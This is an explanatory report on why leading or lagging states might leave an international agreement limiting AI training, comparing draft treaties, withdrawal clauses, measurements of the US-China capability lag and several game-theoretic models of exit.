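# Incentives for leading and lagging states to leave an agreement limiting AI development

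## Background: limits on AI development and what it means to leave them

In an agreement limiting AI development, states promise not to build AI beyond a certain level, or faster than a certain pace, and to hold their companies to the same limits. Most advocates of such an agreement are mainly worried about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, which they fear its makers could not control. They also point to engineered diseases, mass unemployment and wars that a sudden military advantage might start. A state that holds back alone gives the lead to a rival, so the proposals ask states to hold back together. The proposals borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control, including its rules for withdrawal.

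No agreement limiting AI development is in force. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed only to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The talks had not yet taken place by mid-November, and public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes (2026) in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*. The evidence on leaving an AI agreement therefore comes from draft treaties, models and what states did under other treaties.

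### Two proposals

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty text of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead, and other states would join them. The central limit is on training, the computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its performance, and is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. A run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run. The draft forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* adds a lower ceiling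 of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit, and around thirty models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by that year. States could keep using the models they have but could not train new ones on that scale. The draft measures computing power in Nvidia H100 chips. To make the rule checkable, it requires every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

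A cap on computation alone would not limit AI capability for long, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that uses 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods that would greatly raise general capability or cut the computation required, on methods for training outside monitored sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international technical body would classify this research as either banned or controlled, and controlled research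 could continue under observation. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robotics, would remain unrestricted.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds as Scher and colleagues' proposal and almost the same terms of withdrawal. But it gives the main decisions to a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, whereas Scher and colleagues leave them to the United States and China by consensus.

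The second proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story, intended as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of such deals, the United States and China in this story agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the two governments' intervention, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the same story, according to the July 2026 launch post, also titled *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

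Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, describes different mechanics from MIRI's. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side may audit. Development then continues under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together at the same rate. The plan also makes AI research public, which lets companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

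What a state gains by leaving depends partly on where the limit is set. MIRI's draft would cap new training below the scale of models already in use, possibly for decades. A state that left Plan A's pause would start with AI as capable as the best human experts, and could use it to do AI research. Gan's model assumes that a given amount of computing power yields progress ten times as fast once AI surpasses human scientists as it did when AI first automated programming. If that is even roughly right, a month outside the pause would produce far more progress than a month outside MIRI's limits.

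### Exit, secret violation, refusal and expiry

Exit means open withdrawal, in which a state announces that it no longer accepts the limits, either through the treaty's exit procedure or by declaring that it will immediately stop complying.

A secret violator stays in the agreement, keeps the benefits of membership, and trains models or does banned research where it hopes inspectors will not look, but it can do this only on a small scale. The AI Futures Project estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a violator using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A state that leaves openly can try to use all its chips, more than sixty times as many, and no longer risks being caught cheating. However, the other members learn of its decision at once, and after years of inspections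 they know where its data centres are. They can restart their own development, cut off its supply of chips, or attack.

Scher and colleagues make the same distinction. Their inspections and whistleblower rules are meant to detect covert violations and do not prevent overt ones. For overt violations, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres. A state could also combine the two routes by preparing in secret while still a member and announcing its exit once the preparations were far enough along.

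Refusing to join an agreement differs from leaving one, because a state that stays out never accepted the limit and the members can plan around it from the start. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, while North Korea signed it and then left. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual one. Salib is discussing whether China would join, but the same grievance could lead a member that had joined under pressure to leave.

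Expiry releases all members on a date they know in advance, so the release itself gives nobody a head start. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, after Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. But Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers who expect no renewal can spend the final months or years preparing for the expiry. Plan A's restart in 2040 is similar to expiry, since the members would end the pause by agreement rather than leave it.

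### Notice periods and "extraordinary events"

Arms-control treaties usually let a member withdraw if it gives some months' notice and states that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". In the usual wording, which MIRI's draft copies, the state itself decides whether such events have occurred, and no court or council has to agree. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush cited the threat of missiles from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea cited American hostility when it left the NPT in 2003. Many members do not recognise that withdrawal, but North Korea continued its weapons programme.

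The notice period matters more, because it gives the remaining members time to respond. Its length varies a good deal, both among the treaties that Finke and Scher et al. use as precedents and between their own proposals.

| Agreement | Notice | Reason the leaving state must give |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
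| New START | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| START (1991) | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 1 year | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | None |
| AI limits, as Finke recommends | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| AI limits, in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Extraordinary events |

The two AI proposals differ widely because they are designed for different kinds of departure. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that was far behind but obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Members must be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. Finke sets the notice period at four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Without such an outsider, Finke would include no withdrawal clause.

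Scher and colleagues worry about what a member might do after leaving, so their withdrawal clause requires it to hand over or disable all its monitored chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips during the twelve-month withdrawal period, under the other members' supervision. Afterwards it remains exposed to sanctions and, if it works towards superintelligence, to attack. They know of no earlier treaty whose withdrawal terms go so far. A state that obeyed them would leave without the hardware to compete. A state that wants to leave to build stronger AI therefore has to defy the withdrawal clause as well as the limits, and the clause protects the other members only as far as they can enforce it. The commentary concedes that enforcement is hard and suggests stronger devices: switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, chips that stop working unless several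 governments renew their licences, or data centres in third countries that could seize them.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member may withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause if all the other members consent, or if the parties' intentions or the nature of the treaty imply a right to do so. Under narrow conditions, it may also cite a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances as grounds for leaving. Finke thinks those conditions could be met if a state outside the treaty had a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

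### Level under the limit, unequal outside it

The permitted frontier is the most capable AI, or the largest training run, that an agreement allows. MIRI's draft sets this at 10²⁴ FLOP for new training. Under Plan A, it rises until 2035 and then stays at the level of top human experts until 2040. Latent capacity is the chips, electricity, staff and unused methods that a state could turn to AI development after leaving the agreement. A leader is a state at or near the permitted frontier with enough latent capacity to go beyond it quickly. A laggard is behind the leader in capability, latent capacity, or both.

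A state's capability is easy to see, but its latent capacity is not, and the two can differ widely. Suppose two states are under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the first with 100,000 H100 chips and the second with 10,000. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose both states get 40 percent of that in practice. The first completes the largest permitted run in seven hours and the second in just under three days. Both have models at the limit, so anyone comparing those models would call the two countries equal. If both left the agreement and began a run a hundred times larger, the first would finish in 29 days and the second in about 290. By the definition above, the second state was a laggard all along.

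A visible gap in capability can mislead in the same way. In Gan's model, a laggard that is six months behind when the leader stops needs twelve months to catch up, because most of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and it has less and less left to copy. If the laggard has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. Computing power also keeps growing during a pause that everyone honours, so latent capacity rises while the capability gap stays the same.

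Judging which states threaten an agreement therefore requires knowing both which would want to leave and which could achieve something decisive by leaving. Whether a state wants to leave depends on how it fares inside the agreement, what it expects outside, and how it thinks the others would respond. A decisive gain could be a lead large enough for the state to impose its will before the others could catch up or resist, or a capability so dangerous that it hardly matters whether its owner is ahead. The states that want to leave may not be the ones that could make such a gain. A country far behind might be desperate to leave even though it could do little afterward. The leading country could upset the balance within months but might see no reason to try.

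## How far behind a lagging state is

"Seven months behind" describes only one kind of distance between two states. The capability gap is the difference in what their AI can do on a given day, measured in points on a test or index. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the laggard's present level. Catch-up time is how long the laggard would need to reach the leader's present level. The laggard's latent capacity largely determines how fast it could advance after that.

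How many months a given gap in capability amounts to depends on how fast the leader is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which only their makers hold. The best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. For closed models that length doubles every 5.5 months, so the open models were 5.5 × log₂ 1.74, or about 4.4, months behind. If it doubled twice as fast, the same gap would be a lag of 2.2 months. If both sides stopped for a year, a lagging state that had been six months behind would be eighteen months behind by the calendar, although neither side's AI had changed.

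In practice, the same gap in scores can represent different numbers of months at different times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2025 the best American models took seven months to gain about seven points, from OpenAI's o3 in April to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. In the first months of 2026, open models were eight points behind closed ones on average, which Epoch AI equated to only four months.

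Catch-up time can be longer or shorter than the lag. In Gan's model, it is longer for a laggard that runs out of things to copy. It may be shorter for a laggard with plenty of chips, because the laggard can see which methods worked for the leader. Nobody has observed a catch-up time between the United States and China, since American companies have never stopped advancing.

Comparing three invented states with the leader shows how much the measures can differ. The leader and Evenland are the two states from the earlier example. Both are at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the leader has 100,000 H100 chips and Evenland has 10,000. Nearland is six months behind the leader and has 100,000 chips. Farland is three years behind and has 100 chips, worth about $3 million at 2025 prices.

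| | Evenland | Nearland | Farland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | None | The leader's last six months of progress | The leader's last three years of progress |
| Calendar lag | None | 6 months | 3 years |
| Catch-up time | None | 4.4 months | At least 290 days |
| Chips, as a share of the leader's | 10% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Time to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 79 years |

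Nearland's 4.4 months comes from Gan's model. Farland's 290 days is only the time its chips would need for a run at the limit. Its engineers would also have to know how to carry out the run.

Evenland is the leader's closest rival by capability gap or calendar lag. Nearland is the closest by latent capacity, since it would catch up in a few months and could then match any training run the leader attempted. Farland would also catch up surprisingly quickly, reaching the limit in about a year, but only because the limit is low. It would then need most of a century to do a training run a hundred times larger.

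### The United States and China

Most published figures for the gap between American and Chinese AI measure it in time. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and finds how long ago the leading American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, fourteen months after GPT-4 came out. When the data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was then eight months old. Finke's proposal assumes that the seven-month American lead will continue.

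More recent measurements put the lag at three to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. In cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored in October what the best closed models had scored six to seven months before. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

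Some of the difference comes from the day on which the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until the next Chinese release. Epoch's seven-month figure is an average over three years, including the long wait for a Chinese model better than GPT-4.

Raschka and Barry also compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The results are usually similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But the best open American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the day that Kimi was 93 days behind. The gap between open and closed models therefore indicates how far behind China is only as long as Chinese companies lead in open models and publish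 their best work. Raschka points out that companies on either side may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The lag varies with the skill, too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an overall lag of four months in May 2026, but one of about seven months in September on a visual test in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. In cybersecurity, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

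The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on those whose questions are public and eight to ten months on those whose questions are private. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, or tune their models to similar ones, which raises scores more than ability. If so, the shortest published lags are probably too short. Old tests can also hide a gap because they become too easy. For models from 2023, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, uses tests from that time, including simple multiple-choice questions. Today's best models would answer nearly all of them correctly, so the same tests would show hardly any gap between them. Raschka avoids this problem by using an index designed to put models from different years on one scale.

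### Borrowed progress and chips

Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not show how much of China's progress would continue after an exit. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, based on domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are using distillation more widely and that it could undercut American limits on chip sales.

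Distillation can help a lagging state catch up with a leader, but it is a poor way to pass one. If the leader had stopped at the permitted frontier, a laggard that left could use the leader's models to approach that level, but would need its own research to go further. It might also lose access to foreign resources. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects that interval to stretch to twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). So the company behind China's best downloadable model may depend on foreign computing power for half its pace, and the countries that host it could cut off access in response to an exit.

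Test scores are a poor guide to a state's computing power. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, a model from the American company xAI, both scored about 139. They came out a month apart in early 2025, but Grok 3 took nearly ninety times as much computation to train. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, likewise judged that Moonshot was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI despite having far fewer resources when it released Kimi K3. Such efficiency helps a laggard keep up, but if both sides left an agreement, the American companies could adopt the same methods and run them on many more chips.

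The largest Chinese data centres have far less computing capacity than the largest American ones, which suggests that China would find it harder to do a very large training run at a single site. The gap in total capacity between the two countries may be different, because a state can spread its chips over many sites.

More capacity takes time to build. According to figures that Finke cites, the fastest a frontier data centre has been built is four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site takes twelve months. Chips already running when a state leaves are therefore much more useful to it than chips on order, especially if the exit has alarmed the states that supply them.

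### States further behind

European and Gulf countries are behind both the United States and China, though how far again depends on the measure. In May 2025 the French company Mistral AI released Mistral Medium 3, which scored 135 on Epoch AI's index. The best American model at the time scored 147, and Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 139. France was therefore twelve points behind the leader. The gap looked smaller when measured in time, because Mistral's model was about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released only six and a half months earlier.

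The United Arab Emirates was much further behind when its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B in May 2023. The model scored 102 against GPT-4's 126 and took about 1 percent as much computation to train. Both comparisons are old, and either country's position may have changed since. Smaller states can train their own models. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained one on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

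A rich Gulf state could raise its latent capacity quickly by buying chips. It would be behind in capability but well supplied with hardware, the opposite of Evenland and similar to the outsider that worries Finke. How much of that hardware it could use after leaving the agreement would depend on who owned the chips, who maintained them and whether more would arrive.

Open models make it even harder to rank states. Any state with enough hardware to run Kimi K3.1 Pro can download it and use AI about three months behind the best that American companies sell. Being able to run the model doesn't show that the state could build the next one. It would need its own chips and researchers to push past the permitted frontier, though it might not need many of either to misuse an existing model.

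### Gan's scenario

Gan's model turns these distances into a race with definite speeds. Capability, written F, runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's monthly progress is

φ(F) × √(x × K)

where K is the leader's total computing power and x is the share of it that goes into making AI more capable. K doubles every six months. At full speed x is one half, while another 5 percent of the computing power goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. The term φ(F) stands for the productivity of research, which rises tenfold between 0 and 1 because better AI helps to build the next one. Because of the square root, four times the computing power only doubles the speed.

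At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to get from 0 to halfway and only about 3 more to reach 1. The capability gap therefore widens even if the laggard stays the same number of months behind. Gan's equation gives the following positions for a leader at full speed and a laggard that stays six months behind.

| Months since the start | Leader | Laggard | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
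| 0 | 0.000 | −0.058 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.099 |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.099 | 0.195 |
| 18 | 1.000 | 0.294 | 0.706 |

If a state stays six months behind the leader, the gap in AI capability grows twelvefold as AI advances. The gap is modest when AI has just automated engineering. By the time the leader's AI surpasses every human scientist, the lagging state's AI has covered less than a third of the distance to that level.

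The laggard in Gan's scenario starts six months behind, but nothing holds it there. Its monthly progress is

own research + δ × (F − F_B)

where F_B is the laggard's capability and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. Gan takes two targets from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: a lead of four to eight months, set at six, and a catch-up time of about twelve. The values that fit them are a δ of 10.6 percent and a laggard that owes 81 percent of its initial progress to diffusion. Its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same date and level of capability. Given the square root, the leader would be that slow if it used less than 2 percent of its usual research computing power.

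As Gan says, all these numbers are inputs to a scenario, not estimates of what the United States, China or any other country can do. The six-month lag is within the range of present measurements, but the scenario applies it to a future in which AI already automates engineering. The twelve-month catch-up time is a judgement not based on any measurement, and the weakness of the laggard's own research follows from it. The split between diffusion and the laggard's own research also depends heavily on the assumed lead. In a simpler version with constant speeds and a twelve-month catch-up time, diffusion supplies 94 percent of the laggard's progress if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight.

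A state like Evenland, which has the leader's capability but a tenth of its chips, does better in the model. If computing power were the only difference, Evenland would start at about 32 percent (√0.1) of the leader's speed. It would fall behind more slowly than its chip count suggests, until the leader's better AI began to speed up the leader's research as well.

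## When leaving is worth the gamble

A state considering leaving an agreement cannot know whether the others will restart their own development in time to deny it any lasting gain. Its choice depends on three values. C is what the state gets if everyone keeps cooperating. T is what it gets from an unanswered exit, in which it secures its gains before the others' response can undo them. R is what it gets from a contested race, in which the others restart development and compete. Leaving is tempting only if T is greater than C, and the prospect of a race deters the state only if R is less than C.

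Suppose the state believes that its exit has a chance q of going unanswered. Leaving is then worth, on average,

q × T + (1 − q) × R

while staying is worth C. The two are equal when

q = (C − R) / (T − R)

This value of q is the break-even chance of success. A state does better by leaving if its real chance is higher, so a lower break-even chance means a stronger motive to leave. A state that does almost as well by cooperating as it would by winning has to be nearly certain of success before it leaves, but a slim chance is enough if cooperation is hardly better than a race.

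### Gan's payoffs

Gan gives a formula for each value. It takes what a state would have, multiplies it by the chance that no catastrophe destroys it, and subtracts the costs:

C = (1 − p₀) × (Y + χZ) − d

T = (1 − p₁) × (Y + Z) − c

R = (1 − p₂) × (Y + χZ) − c

| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Value of surviving, apart from any strategic control | 1 |
| Z | Additional value of having all the strategic control | 4 |
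| χ | Share of control the state expects in a contested race | 50% |
| p₀ | Chance of catastrophe if neither state advances its AI | 10% |
| p₁ | Chance of catastrophe if one state advances | 20% |
| p₂ | Chance of catastrophe if both advance | 40% |
| c | Cost of active development | 0.8 |
| d | Cost of pausing | 0.2 |

With these numbers, C is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, T is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and R is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. The break-even chance is 1.5 / 2.2, or 68 percent. If the others answer its exit, a state loses 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from the greater risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the cost of development.

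All the inputs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z. The result is sensitive to them. If Z were 2, an unanswered exit would be worth exactly as much as cooperation, so neither state would gain by leaving even if it were certain to succeed. If Z were 8, a 50 percent chance of success would be enough to justify leaving.

In Gan's game, a state that advances secretly while remaining a party to the agreement gambles that inspectors won't find out in time. Inspectors can deter a secret advance even if they would miss two attempts out of three, because a violator loses more if it is caught (1.5) than it gains if it isn't (0.7).

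When a state leaves openly, the others have nothing to detect, and it succeeds only if it can secure its gains before they respond. The break-even formula still applies because it uses only the three values, though those values may change. The sanctions and strikes in MIRI's draft treaty would lower R for the state that left. If they lowered it by 0.5, the state would need a 74 percent chance of success instead of 68 percent. A head start in the race would raise R and make leaving more attractive.

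### When one state expects to win more

Gan's baseline gives each state half of the control in a contested race, even though one starts six months behind. A leader with better AI and more chips would presumably expect more than half. The table shows the break-even chances that Gan's formulas give for other shares of control, with everything else at the baseline. Gan's paper does not report these chances, although its measure of the laggard's temptation at a 40 percent share works out to the same 57 percent.

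| Expected share of control in a race | C | T | R | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.58 | 3.20 | 1.72 | None: staying is always better |
| 70% | 3.22 | 3.20 | 1.48 | None: staying is always better |
| 60% | 2.86 | 3.20 | 1.24 | 83% |
| 50% | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 68% |
| 40% | 2.14 | 3.20 | 0.76 | 57% |
| 30% | 1.78 | 3.20 | 0.52 | 47% |
| 20% | 1.42 | 3.20 | 0.28 | 39% |

Suppose the leader expects 60 percent of control and the laggard 40 percent. Leaving is worth the gamble for the leader only if the chance of an unanswered exit is at least 83 percent, but for the laggard 57 percent is enough. Compared with cooperation, an unanswered exit would gain the leader 0.34 and the laggard 1.06, about three times as much. If the other side answers, the leader loses 1.62 and the laggard 1.38. The laggard gains more from success because T is the same for both, since whoever succeeds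 takes all the control and the leader already expects most of it.

If its share is above about 69 percent, the leader prefers cooperation even to an exit that is certain to succeed. Leaving would add ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and require the leader to pay for development, and it would gain only the remaining share, which is less than a third. Even a laggard that expected no control in a race would need about a 26 percent chance of success to break even, because it values its survival and would have to pay for the race.

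These figures measure how much a state wants to leave. Its actual chance of leaving without a response depends on chips and response times, which the payoffs don't include. A laggard that needs a 57 percent chance to make leaving worthwhile may have a much smaller one.

A weak laggard also has trouble deterring the leader. In Gan's model, the state left behind answers an exit only if a race is worth more to it than waiting. If it waits while its rival advances, it gets

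(1 − p₁) × Y − d

which is 0.6 in the baseline: survival without any control. A race is worth more than that only to a state that expects over a third of the control. A weaker laggard would let the leader go, and the leader's exit would certainly succeed. The leader would still have little use for this freedom. With a share between 67 and 69 percent it would gain at most 0.1 by leaving, and with a larger share it would lose.

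### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The conclusion that the laggard has the stronger motive to leave relies most on the formula for C, which assumes that a cooperating state keeps the share of control it would have won in a race. That is plausible for a pause that freezes both states where they are, but less so for an agreement that makes them equal. Evenland has a tenth of the leader's chips, but is the leader's equal as long as both obey the limit. Suppose cooperation gave each state half of the control, while a race would divide it 60 to 40. C would then be 2.5 for both. To justify leaving, the leader would need a 64 percent chance and the laggard 71 percent, so the leader would have the stronger motive.

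T rests on the assumption that success brings full control. This is a strong assumption for a laggard, since passing a leader that has stopped is some way short of dominating it. Gan acknowledges this, saying that the game describes stakes in which even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a state can use that lead before either side's AI surpasses all human experts. If an unanswered exit would bring the laggard only three quarters of full control, the laggard would need an 84 percent chance of success to justify leaving, slightly more than the leader needs when success brings full control. If it would bring less than about two thirds, the laggard would do better to stay.

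The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose the leader thinks each of the three risks of catastrophe is a fifth of Gan's figure, so 2, 4 and 8 percent. Although it expects 60 percent of the control in a race, a 48 percent chance would be enough for it to leave. A laggard that accepts Gan's figures needs a 57 percent chance, so a leader that thinks the risk is much lower can be more tempted to leave than the laggard.

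Greater fear of catastrophe makes leaving less attractive, but only up to a point. With equal shares, raising the risk of catastrophe in a two-state race from 40 to 50 percent raises the break-even chance from 68 to 72 percent. Once the risk passes about 53 percent, the state left behind would rather wait than add to the danger by racing. Its rival could then leave without fearing a response, so the agreement could fail even though both governments fear a race. Gan finds this problem with the risks from the paper's own simulation, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would not respond to a laggard's breakout, so monitoring could not deter one. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause.

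So far each state has assumed that the other will stay. A state that suspects its rival will leave has another reason to leave itself, because waiting while a rival advances is the worst outcome in Gan's baseline. Suppose each state thinks there is an even chance that the other is about to leave, and that the other's exit would have an even chance of succeeding despite a response. If both leave at once, they enter a contested race. The leader's break-even chance then falls from 83 to 66 percent and the laggard's from 57 to 53 percent. The leader's falls much further because it has more to lose by being late. Mutual suspicion therefore makes both states more likely to leave and narrows the gap between their break-even chances.

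The least certain assumption is that governments weigh such odds at all. Gan treats them as risk-neutral, meaning they accept any gamble with a better outcome on average. A cautious government would demand better odds, and one that expected to lose power anyway might accept worse. The game also has only one round, so a state that leaves cannot rejoin and the others cannot punish it later. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make an agreement easier to sustain, because each side would have future cooperation to lose.

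### A model in which the leader is tempted

Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach a different result for unequal rivals in *Part III* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. These guarantees come from a secure processor attached to an AI chip, which can prove to outsiders what the chip has computed or stop the chip from doing forbidden work. They ask when two states with such chips would keep an agreement.

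They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of both catastrophe and defeat at 0. W is the value of winning the race, D the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement if

W × (1 − D) × P < 1

In their example W is 1.5 and D is 10 percent, so the agreement holds as long as P is below 74 percent. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that value territory and resources in proportion to their size, which would put the value of winning between 2 and 10, and states content with their present position, which would put it near 1. They base D on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk would be higher without coordination.

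This 74 percent is not comparable with Gan's 68 percent, because P is the chance of winning the whole race, including a win after the other side has answered, whereas q covers only exits that nobody answers in time. The 74 percent limit is also sensitive to the values assigned to each outcome. If winning were worth 2, the limit would drop to 56 percent. Aarne and Petrie admit that it is unrealistic to count defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. If defeat were worth 0.3, the limit would be 68 percent.

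Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning outside the agreement. With the example's values, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, more than cooperation. The laggard's 20 percent chance is worth only 0.27, and the laggard would stay even if leaving first tripled that chance. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such a leader might still join, given plausible values. At W = 1.5, it would join only if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 percent or the laggard made concessions that raised the value of cooperation to the leader.

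The laggard is tempted to leave in Gan's model, while the leader is tempted in Aarne and Petrie's, because the two models value cooperation differently. Gan lets a leader keep its advantage inside the agreement. Aarne and Petrie give both states a payoff of 1 for cooperating, however strong they are outside the agreement, so by joining, the leader loses its advantage and the laggard avoids probable defeat. Which state is likelier to leave a real agreement therefore depends on which model the agreement resembles. A pause that leaves the gap in place resembles Gan's, while a low cap that lets the laggard catch up is closer to Aarne and Petrie's.

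Aarne and Petrie also use their inequality to compare two ways of enforcing an agreement through chips. Under the first, the chips only report what they are doing. Either state can abandon the limits at any time, but the other sees this quickly and can turn all its own chips to the race, so P stays close to one half. Under the second, the chips block forbidden work. A state that secretly discovered how to unlock its own chips could use all of them while its rival's remained locked, so P might be much higher. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the first kind of agreement, though easier to abandon, would probably be more stable.

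The drawback of leaving chips unlocked is that states could start a very fast and dangerous race if the agreement collapsed, though that prospect might discourage anyone from starting one. Aarne and Petrie would prefer to lock the chips if a state could gain a decisive lead within hours of breaking the rules, before anyone could respond. They thought this implausible in 2025.

### RAND's race to AGI

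In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the problem as a choice of speed. Two countries each choose a steady or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them will be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The winner gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

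At equal speeds each country has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x and the faster one's rises to 1 − x. Accelerating alone therefore adds 0.5 − x to a country's chance, and it pays if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If the added danger from accelerating is smaller than the gain from accelerating alone, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the danger is larger, restraint can last because neither country gains by accelerating alone, but a race can also last because neither gains by slowing down alone. Suppose being first is worth 8 more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. The expected gain is 2, so restraint is stable only if the countries count the added danger as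 a loss of more than 2.

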